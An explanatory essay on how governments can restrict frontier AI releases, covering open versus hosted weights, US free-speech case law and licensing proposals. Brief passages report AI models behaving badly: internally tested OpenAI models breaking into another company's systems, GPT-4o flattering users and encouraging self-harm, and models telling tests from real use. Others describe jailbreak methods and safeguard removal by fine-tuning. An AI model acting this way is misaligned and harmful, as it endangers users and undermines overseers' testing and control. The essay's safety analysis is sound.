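# How governments can restrict the release of frontier AI models, and what limits each option

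## What a release is and where a government can step in

Governments can stop, delay or set conditions on the release of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in several ways. They can use laws written for AI, apply older powers over trade, competition or public contracts, or, in a few cases, make requests that a company finds hard to refuse. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of their time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when a better one appears. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead and also counts Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers.

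### Weights, and two ways to share a model

Training a frontier AI model produces a very large file of numbers. These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units, and each number, or weight, sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network produces useful outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

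A developer can share a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through an app, or their software sends it requests through a programming interface, and they receive only its answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model privately, change it by further training (called fine-tuning) and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues describe finer grades of release, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code, but what matters most to a government is whether the weights leave the developer's control.

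*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. But publication lets researchers examine the model directly, lets organisations that could never pay for a training run adapt the model to a neglected language or a specialist job, and lets a hospital or a bank keep its data on its own machines.

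### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from the training data. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones.

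A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues give examples: a user writes the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data, or splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model fully resistant. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, since it was objecting to an order against its own products. Bengio and colleagues, who had no such interest, also found that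 modern systems remain persistently vulnerable, so a rule that allowed only jailbreak-proof models would currently block every model.

A developer that discovers a jailbreak on a hosted service can patch it for everyone. Someone with a downloaded copy hardly needs a jailbreak. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a user can trivially switch off external filters, and that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, because the model never learns it, but the results are uneven. Some experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, while one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model, was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attack and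 defence draw on much the same knowledge.

### The harms at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three families. Misuse covers people who deliberately use a model to do harm, for instance in fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Malfunction covers failures of the system itself, from false information and faulty code to a loss of human control over it. Systemic risks arise from wide use across society, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's ability to think and decide for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

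Controlling release addresses misuse most directly, because an attacker needs access to the model. It is less effective against malfunctions, which can cause damage before release. It does little about systemic effects, which build up over years and across many models, so withholding one model changes the total only slightly.

### From training to withdrawal

A government that acts during training has almost nothing to undo. The developer loses time and money if it has to stop, but no customer loses a service and no copy is in circulation. It is hard to know whether to act at this stage, because the finished model does not exist yet and new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

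The next stage is use inside the company, which can begin long before the public hears of a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders see very little of this, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the product. A company can shut such a model down at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased one only afterwards (OpenAI, 2026).

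The law on internal use is unsettled. California and New York explicitly cover it, but Kwon and Casper found that neither state defined key words that determine when its law applies, such as "extensively". A federal bill from 2025 would be enforceable only against systems released externally. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models, partly in public and partly in private to regulators.

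Many developers then give a model to a few selected partners and widen access in steps, a practice called staged release. At first, the developer knows every user and can cut any of them off. Casper and colleagues recommend the same approach before weights are published, since a trial period can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. However, the trial tests the safeguards only lightly, because trusted companies have little reason to attack them as hard as some members of the public will.

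Public hosted access is largely reversible. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. Governments can also force a withdrawal, as the United States did in June 2026 when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. But nobody can reverse the use people have already made of a model's answers. That includes distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Withdrawal also harms users who depend on a model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe businesses and government users in allied countries who lost access in June without warning or any contractual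 remedy.

A government cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI could not recall and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Stolen weights could not be recalled either, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Withdrawal after release, the last point at which a government can act, is therefore a strong measure if the weights have not been published or stolen and a weak one otherwise.

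### The options

Eight kinds of measure are available, and governments often combine them.

- Licensing forbids a developer to train, use or release a model without prior government approval.
- Pre-release review means that a government body or another outside party tests a model before release, with or without power to block it.
- Disclosure duties oblige developers to publish, or to report to officials, what they know about a model's risks and about serious incidents.
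- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes.
- Competition law lets authorities act against mergers, exclusive deals and other conduct that entrenches a dominant company.
- Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it supplies a technology to foreigners.
- Market withdrawal powers let a regulator order a company to take a model off the market.
- Purchasing power lets a government, as a large customer, write conditions into its contracts or buy elsewhere.

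Licensing and pre-release review apply before a model causes harm, while liability applies mostly afterward. However, the fear of a lawsuit also affects what a company is willing to release, and a government may order a model withdrawn before anyone has been harmed. Officials who act early have to rely on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Officials will have better evidence if they wait, but if the weights are public by then, that evidence may be useful for little more than a claim for damages.

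Governments also differ in whether they order a company to restrict a release or ask it to. The US government used its legal power when it issued the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, argues that the Anthropic order served as an implicit threat and made OpenAI's restriction voluntary in name only. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but it is plausible because a company will weigh a request differently once it has seen what the same government can do to a competitor. Informal pressure is quick and needs no new statute, but it leaves the company without a formal order to challenge in court and the public without stated reasons.

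### One model, released two ways

Suppose a company releases a new model. Within a week, the government has evidence that the model gives criminals serious help in attacking water utilities, and orders the company to stop.

If the model is a hosted service, the company can switch it off within hours, which ends all use at home and abroad, including by people who had found a jailbreak. Investigators can start with the company's logs, if it kept them, to see who asked for what during the week. The shutdown doesn't recover attack code that the model has already written, or outputs that a competitor has collected for distillation. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the company can restore the service just as quickly.

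A company can instead publish the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. It first offered the model as a hosted service in mid-July 2026, but had to stop taking new subscriptions after three days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Until Moonshot released the weights on July 27, a government could have ended all access with one order to the company. The file was 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about three and a half hours, or some 48 times in a week.

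An order to the developer of a model like that would still have some effect. The developer would take down its own copy, and sites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, could remove theirs. Bengio and colleagues regard such removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Law-abiding companies in the country would probably stop using the model. Running a model of this size also takes data-centre hardware, so the government could turn to the cloud companies that rent it out. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

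The copies on private machines and on servers abroad would keep running, and the company would have no list of them and no way to send them a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the monitoring that would still be possible: identifying marks in the model or its outputs, checks on modified versions that people host publicly, and patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, which hint at what downloaders may be doing. These methods catch only some misuse. A mistaken order would not stop those copies either, which is one reason Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without their own frontier developer to keep open-weight models in case they lose access to foreign services.

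## Free speech law and the developers' own release decisions, 1979–2022

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep them out of circulation has to act before publication. In the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters, the law protects publishers most strongly at that stage. The First Amendment guarantees freedom of speech and of the press. Courts treat a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication, as the most serious way to violate it, and they rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that such an order requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

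### Bomb designs and computer code in court

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found a danger great enough to justify blocking publication. The Progressive, a magazine, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, which bans the disclosure of weapon-design data by anyone with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The magazine replied that the facts were already public. Judge Warren accepted that some of them were, and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found concepts in the article that he could not find anywhere in public, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner. He granted the injunction because the magazine could win its rights back later if he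 wrongly silenced it, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

No higher court reviewed Judge Warren's reasoning. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on the legal limits of AI regulation, recounts that the Press Connection, a newspaper, printed a letter on the same subject and the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and the magazine ran the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that judges still draw on Warren's opinion in secrecy cases, but it binds no other court. The injunction also covered only the magazine and the people connected with it, so anyone else who could assemble the same facts remained free to publish them.

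In the 1990s the US government tried to stop encryption software from spreading abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper on it with the source code, the human-readable text of the program. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. President Clinton moved these controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, but posting code online still counted as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

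Bernstein sued, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. The procedure also lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The President could hold an application indefinitely, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

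The majority kept its holding narrow. It gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs, and wrote that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Nelson dissented. He saw even source code as mainly a tool, because most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages, not discuss how the code works. The ruling lost its force as precedent in September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

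Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained the code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts then consider what the code can do when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the test the judges described, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them. Because the Commerce Department had just amended its rules, the judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether national security outweighed free exchange. They also did not rule on Junger's claim, recorded in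 the Harvard Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001), that the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), film studios sued defendants who had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from film DVDs, on their website. The studios relied on a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that a program, unlike a recipe, can take effect at the click of a mouse, without a person having to read and follow it. Because the order targeted what DeCSS did rather than any ideas it conveyed, it had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The judges left the wider scope of protection for code unsettled. They were also applying a ban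 that Congress had already written, so the case offers little guidance on when officials may decide, applicant by applicant, who can publish. Read together with Bernstein, it suggests that a clear ban on tools with a specific harmful function is easier to defend than a licensing system that relies on official discretion.

In January 2000, before any final ruling, the Commerce Department loosened the encryption controls, and the larger panel never decided Bernstein's case. A new exception let people post publicly available source code after notifying the government. The Sixth Circuit noted that most other encryption software in electronic form still needed an export licence.

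By then the rules had become hard to defend on practical grounds. The same program could leave the country freely in a book but needed a licence on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Encryption software also did not qualify for the usual exception for software already available abroad. Model weights are easier to control in one respect, because Snuffle ran on an ordinary computer and a model as large as Kimi K3 does not. But once weights are online, people can copy them as they copied encryption code.

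### GPT-2, the first well-known staged release

While the law on publishing code remained unsettled, AI developers began to restrict releases themselves. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and it published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and finally one with 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models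 grew.

Outside partners did some of this work. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its announcement of the last stage. This offers only limited reassurance, because the 774-million version had been public for only about three months and OpenAI conceded that it could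 not know of every threat.

The delay did not stop others from building similar models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, voluntarily held back their own large models. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He later changed his mind. If he had gone ahead, neither OpenAI nor the government would have had any obvious legal way to stop him.

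No law had required OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-2. The company chose the partners and dates and decided alone what evidence would be enough. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned whether it had deserved so much fanfare. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service, again by its own choice.

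### Which parts of a model count as speech

If a government legally required such a delay, a US court would first ask whether the rule restricted speech at all. If it did, the level of scrutiny would depend on the kind of rule. A rule that singles out certain topics or views faces strict scrutiny, so the government must have a compelling interest and tailor the rule narrowly to it. A rule that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, as in Junger and Corley. An outright order against publishing must meet the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case.

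The source code that trains or runs a model has the best claim to First Amendment protection. Engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it with one another. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment likely covers it, though perhaps less fully in a company than in a university. A rule that targeted what the code does would probably face intermediate scrutiny.

Weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than source code does. Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They add that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but the judges expressly left that question open. A developer could point out that scientists study published weights directly, and that the Bernstein majority looked at how people in a field actually use code.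 Judge Nelson's objection would be strong here, because most people who download a model want to run it. Even if a court gave weights some protection, a rule aimed at what they do would resemble the DeCSS order, which the courts upheld.

Users of a hosted model receive neither code nor weights, so any free speech claim has to rest on the model's outputs or on the choices that shaped them. Barthold (2026) relies on both in *AI + 1A*. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds as editorial judgement, and Barthold sees similar judgement in a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Barthold also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Mark and Scher argue instead that outputs are protected because the user speaks through the model as through any other tool, even if the user controls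 the result less closely than a painter controls a brush. Other scholars reply that a model does not intend to communicate anything, so there is no speech for a listener to receive. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes and said that some of what developers do is expressive.

If outputs are speech, a rule that blocks a model because it might explain how to make a biological weapon is based on content and probably faces strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive that test. They cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, even without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is closest for a developer that knowingly serves such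 a group, and weaker for one that releases a model to the public, because the Court stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech.

In 2025, a federal judge in Orlando became the first to face the question of whether a model's output is speech, and she left it open. The mother of a teenage boy who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot was suing its maker, Character Technologies, which argued that free speech barred her claims. The judge let the suit proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, urged immediate review by a higher court. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the case settled without a definitive answer and argues that the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published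 a similar argument soon after the ruling.

Other courts may have to decide the issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is contesting OpenAI's free speech defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI filed a case closer to release control, suing to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which edits pictures to undress people. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad to be constitutional.

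### Whether a licensing law could survive

Mark and Scher believe Congress could require approval before a developer releases weights or opens hosted access. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their argument centres on the difference between a "classic" prior restraint, which bans publication, and an "administrative" one, which requires a permit. They write that courts can accept a permit system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to court review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The encryption rules failed the first three conditions. A statute could fix all three failures, and an agency would need one from Congress anyway.

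They go too far in adding that a permit system could do without these safeguards if a court found it content-neutral. In the case they cite, Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court still required adequate standards and effective court review. They also admit that a court might not find safety tests content-neutral, because the tests examine the text a model produces. Classifying AI research as secret would be harder still, because it would be a classic prior restraint and, in 2025, they saw no demonstration of destruction by AI comparable to what the government knew about nuclear weapons.

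A prompt decision is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes such licensing, notes that aircraft safety reviews take five to nine years, while AI development cycles often last months. Mark and Scher also worry that administrative procedure may be too slow. A short deadline would help a licensing law in court but leave evaluators less time to find dangerous abilities.

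Critics of pre-approval doubt that safeguards on paper would restrain officials. The Center for Data Innovation points to a much narrower rule, which requires former national security officials to submit their books for review and has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts to legitimate speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration could use its control over a company's revenue to extract concessions about what its models may output. The newsletter DFD objects that if models have some elements of speech, requiring approval before release could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mark and Scher's safeguards answer the part of this objection about delay and vague standards, but they offer less protection against pressure applied in private, which may leave no decision for a judge to review.

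In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's voluntary review in 2026 became "a licensing system in disguise", and that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. Londoño dislikes formal licensing too, but does not argue that it is a prior restraint, and concedes that it would at least bring published reasons and a chance to appeal. Anthropic had neither when the government applied export controls to its models in June 2026, and it got the controls lifted through private negotiations.

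## Proposals to license frontier models, and China's filing rule, 2023

Under a licensing law, a developer could no longer decide alone when a model was safe enough to publish, as OpenAI did in 2019. On May 16, 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take licences away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

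Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and compared it with nuclear power, where nobody can just decide to build a reactor. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and rely on existing agencies. Senator Christopher Coons answered that those agencies lacked money and many of the necessary powers.

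OpenAI was partly asking the government to require what OpenAI already did. According to Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Altman was less enthusiastic about regulation by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and, Fortune (2025) reported, asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

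*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months after the first hearing, made the fullest early argument for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons to regulate frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week users had posted them on several websites.

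Anderljung and colleagues described several ways to enforce safety standards, including voluntary certification and fines, and treated licensing as the strictest. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. If so, they suggested requiring a licence for wide release and possibly another for development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. Congress did not enact it.

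### A licence, step by step

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in detail how such a system could work. It models the system on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the FAA's place.

A developer would have to report how much computing power it plans to use for training, and would need permission to start if the total exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations (compute thresholds have their own problems). Its application would describe the model, the training data, the timetable and the safety measures, and include proof that its data centres are secure. The developer would also have to forecast the model's abilities at set points during training. Officials could halt the run if, a third of the way through, the model matched the best in the world and looked likely to improve much further.

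While training continues, the agency and the developer agree on the requirements the model must meet before release. Aviation requirements are very exact. For example, the power supply for an aircraft's emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Many requirements for AI would be vaguer, so the developer would have to write a safety case. This is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this model gives no serious help with biological weapons", into narrower claims and supports each with evidence.

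The developer then runs the agreed tests and tries to bring out the model's worst behaviour. Officials have full access to the model. They repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add tests the developer has never seen. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. A changed model must repeat many of the tests.

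Approval comes with a document that lists the permitted forms of release, and any other form is illegal. The document can also require outside monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure or particular security measures.

A developer refused a licence needs a way to appeal. Free speech law requires permit systems to provide access to a court, among other safeguards, and the constitutional guarantee of due process may also require a fair hearing. Mark and Scher do not expect due process to be a serious obstacle, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The timing matters because if officials stop an authorised training run halfway through, the company has already spent a great deal of money in reliance on their permission.

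Salvador proposes that the agency and the developer retest the model after release as new techniques make it more capable. The developer would report incidents and admit inspectors, and the agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate. The FAA used a similar power in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked the aircraft. A regulator could suspend a hosted model in the same way, but for open-weight models a licence is useful almost entirely for the steps it requires before release.

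*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Microsoft, for example, would need a data-centre licence for the computers on which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need licences to train and release them. Separate licences would let officials deal with weak security before there was a model to steal.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

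The FDA owes much of its power to a disaster in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The company had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Review now takes six to ten months, according to Salvador, and follows several phases of clinical trials that can each last from a few months to four years. The FDA charged about $4 million for an application with clinical data in the 2024 fiscal year, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of such a system is the experiments that come before the decision.

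Aircraft approval takes five to nine years, but Salvador credits the FAA's process with limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024. This figure overstates the process's success because it excludes two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

Nuclear licensing is even slower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally requires one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it. NuScale, an American company, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. It reported spending more than $500 million preparing the application. The certificate covered only the design, so anyone building the reactor still needed a licence for a particular site.

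Frontier AI moves much faster than any of these industries. In 2024 Salvador estimated that a developer released a new generation of models every one to two years, so even the FDA's six to ten months would take up much of a model's time at the frontier. Planning the tests during training, as in Salvador's scheme, would recover some of that time, but it would not help much if officials found a serious problem at the end.

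AI has no agreed standard for what to test or what counts as a pass, which is a bigger difficulty than time. Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators have largely settled both questions with their industries. Carpenter and Ezell explain what makes drug approval workable. A molecule stays the same after approval. Regulators know most of what can go wrong, including damage to the liver, which breaks down many drugs, and can use trials large enough for reliable statistics to measure how often each problem occurs. Trials also take place in hospitals, where they are observed by doctors and statisticians who do not all work for the manufacturer.

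None of this carries over easily to AI. Users can change a model by fine-tuning it or building software around it, and it is unclear which changes should require new approval. Nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, let alone calculate how likely they are. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, but red-teamers mostly look for problems they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.

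An AI developer might also cheat by submitting one model and releasing another. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Salvador counts such cheating among the hardest problems to solve. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

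Supporters of licensing can reply that it can begin before good tests exist. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that companies test more when a regulator can veto their product, and that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology. This is a fair point, but the early FDA could at least find out whether a medicine poisoned animals. An AI regulator starting now would have to rely much more on its own judgement, which American courts distrust in permit systems. Anderljung and colleagues accept that the tests are immature and want governments to invest in standards before enforcing anything strictly.

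### Capture, cost and expertise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected licensing soon after Altman's testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an article in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that governments could catch them only by watching data centres. Training was also getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. They concluded that too many people to police would eventually be able to train a model of any given ability, and that licensing could delay this by a few years at most.

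Salvador partly agrees. Unlicensed training at the frontier is fairly easy to detect because it takes a lot of money and large data centres, but a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models each year. The objection is strongest against licensing as a permanent barrier and weaker against licensing as a check on the first models with a new ability, since a delay of a few years could be enough to repair vulnerable software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what governments and companies do with it.

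Narayanan and Kapoor also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. They saw the lobbying for licences as an example. If only a few licensed companies could build the best models, those companies would gain influence over policy and over what people can say to a chatbot. A security flaw in one widely used model would affect thousands of applications at once. They preferred that academics, companies and non-profits develop and examine advanced models openly.

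Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen established companies. Their remedies include subsidies for small developers, independent experts, a waiting period before officials may work for companies they have regulated, and regular staff rotation. These measures address regulatory capture better than barriers to entry. A company that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run can probably afford an application fee, so the fee would exclude few serious competitors at the frontier. Delay and uncertainty could do more damage, especially to a new company with only one model to sell. Altman's later change of mind does not settle whether OpenAI wanted protection from competitors in 2023, because a company can want different rules at different times.

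An agency also needs people who understand the technology. Smith observes that most machine learning experts work in industry and universities, and that no existing department is an obvious home for licensing. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and model testing, and the Energy Department has supercomputers and experience handling nuclear secrets. Either would need its own engineers and computing power, and the freedom to act quickly. A regulator without these would depend on developers' accounts of their own models, which is one way regulatory capture begins. Salvador expects a high threshold to leave only a few models for each group of reviewers, though cheaper computing could later produce more than they can handle.

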